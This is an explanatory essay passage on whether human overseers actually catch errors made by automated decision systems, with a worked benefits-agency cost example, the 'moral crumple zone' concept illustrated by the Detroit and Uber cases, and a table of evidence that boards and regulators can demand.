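Suppose a benefits agency decides 100,000 claims a year by hand and wrongly refuses 1,000 people. It is considering a system that would wrongly refuse 2,000 before anyone checked its decisions. Managers believe overseers will catch 90% of these errors, perhaps because they did so in a demonstration with obvious mistakes. That would leave 200 wrongful refusals. If the overseers catch only 30%, 1,400 remain.

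Assume that each wrong refusal costs the claimant €2,000, and that the system saves the agency €500,000 a year, even after paying the overseers.

| | By hand | System, 90% caught | System, 30% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 1,000 | 200 | 1,400 |
| Cost to claimants | €2.0 million | €0.4 million | €2.8 million |
| Agency's saving | – | €0.5 million | €0.5 million |
| Overall gain or loss compared with working by hand | – | Gain of €2.1 million | Loss of €0.3 million |

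The system would be better for everyone if overseers caught as many errors as believed. At the real catch rate, the agency still saves €500,000, but claimants lose €800,000 more than before. The overseers would have to catch half the errors to match the old number of wrong refusals. The table also assumes that the overseers never change a correct decision. If they wrongly refused 1% of the 98,000 claims the system decided correctly, they would add 980 errors.

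The agency may not discover its mistake from its own records. Overseers who catch 30% of 2,000 errors a year make 600 corrections. If managers believe that overseers catch 90% of errors, they will conclude that the system made only about 667 and that about 67 got through. Appeals might seem to confirm this. The overseers actually missed 1,400 errors, but if only 5% of the people wrongly refused file appeals, the agency will receive 70 justified appeals, close to the 67 missed errors its managers expect.

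The supplier gains too, because it can sell a system the agency would otherwise have rejected. It also has less reason to fix errors it thinks somebody else will catch. The EDPS gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sometimes recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments. Its providers relied on doctors to catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge its recommendations with confidence.

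### The moral crumple zone

False assurance can also harm overseers, because they are the easiest people to blame when an error is discovered. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a moral crumple zone. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person nearest to a failure in an automated system may take the blame, which protects the system's reputation and the people who designed it or chose to use it.

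Green describes a case in Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they had put such a system into use.

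Overseers can still be at fault. When an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, investigators found that the safety driver had been watching a television show on her phone, and that Uber hadn't done enough to make sure she was paying attention. The EDPS recommends examining the whole arrangement after a failure, including the training, alerts and procedures. In the benefits agency, an investigator who asks only why an overseer missed one error may never learn that the team misses 70% of errors.

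### Evidence to require before accepting oversight

A regulator, board or works council (a body that represents employees) should ask for evidence that the organisation couldn't produce just by appointing an overseer and sending them on a course.

| Evidence to require | What isn't enough by itself |
|---|---|
| Catch rates and false alarm rates for each important kind of error, with their margins of uncertainty | An override rate, or a rate of agreement with the system |
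| Overseers' predictions on diagnostic cases | Training certificates, or a survey in which overseers say they understand the system |
| Experts' findings from a random sample of approved outputs | A log of the errors that overseers caught |
| What happened after recent overrides, and what overseers say about them in confidence | A job description that gives overseers authority |
| The number of cases per overseer and the time available for each | An instruction to review every case carefully |
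| The total number of wrong decisions, compared with the previous way of working | The accuracy of the system alone |
| A senior manager who answers for the system, and a catch rate below which he must suspend it | The name of the overseer |
| The date of the next test, and the changes that would bring it forward | Results from before the last update |

If an agency claims that its overseers catch at least 90% of errors, they would have to catch all of 29 seeded errors, or at least 45 of 46, before a board could be 95% confident that the claim is true. The agency needs a test this large for each kind of error the claim covers. A lower catch rate may be acceptable if the system makes few errors or its errors do little harm, but the board should agree on the lowest acceptable rate before it sees the results.

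A board decides whether to use the system, so it should ask for the comparison of total errors first. A works council is better placed to find out about caseloads and whether overseers fear punishment. It should be able to ask early, because the AI Act will require employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains. A regulator can insist on seeing the original test data and choose some of the seeded errors itself, so that the organisation can't pass by using easy ones.

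If the organisation has no such evidence, whoever approves the system should assume that overseers catch no errors and ask whether the system would still be acceptable. On that assumption, the benefits agency's system would wrongly refuse 2,000 people a year, twice as many as staff do by hand, so the agency shouldn't start using it until a test shows that its overseers can catch at least half of those wrongful refusals.
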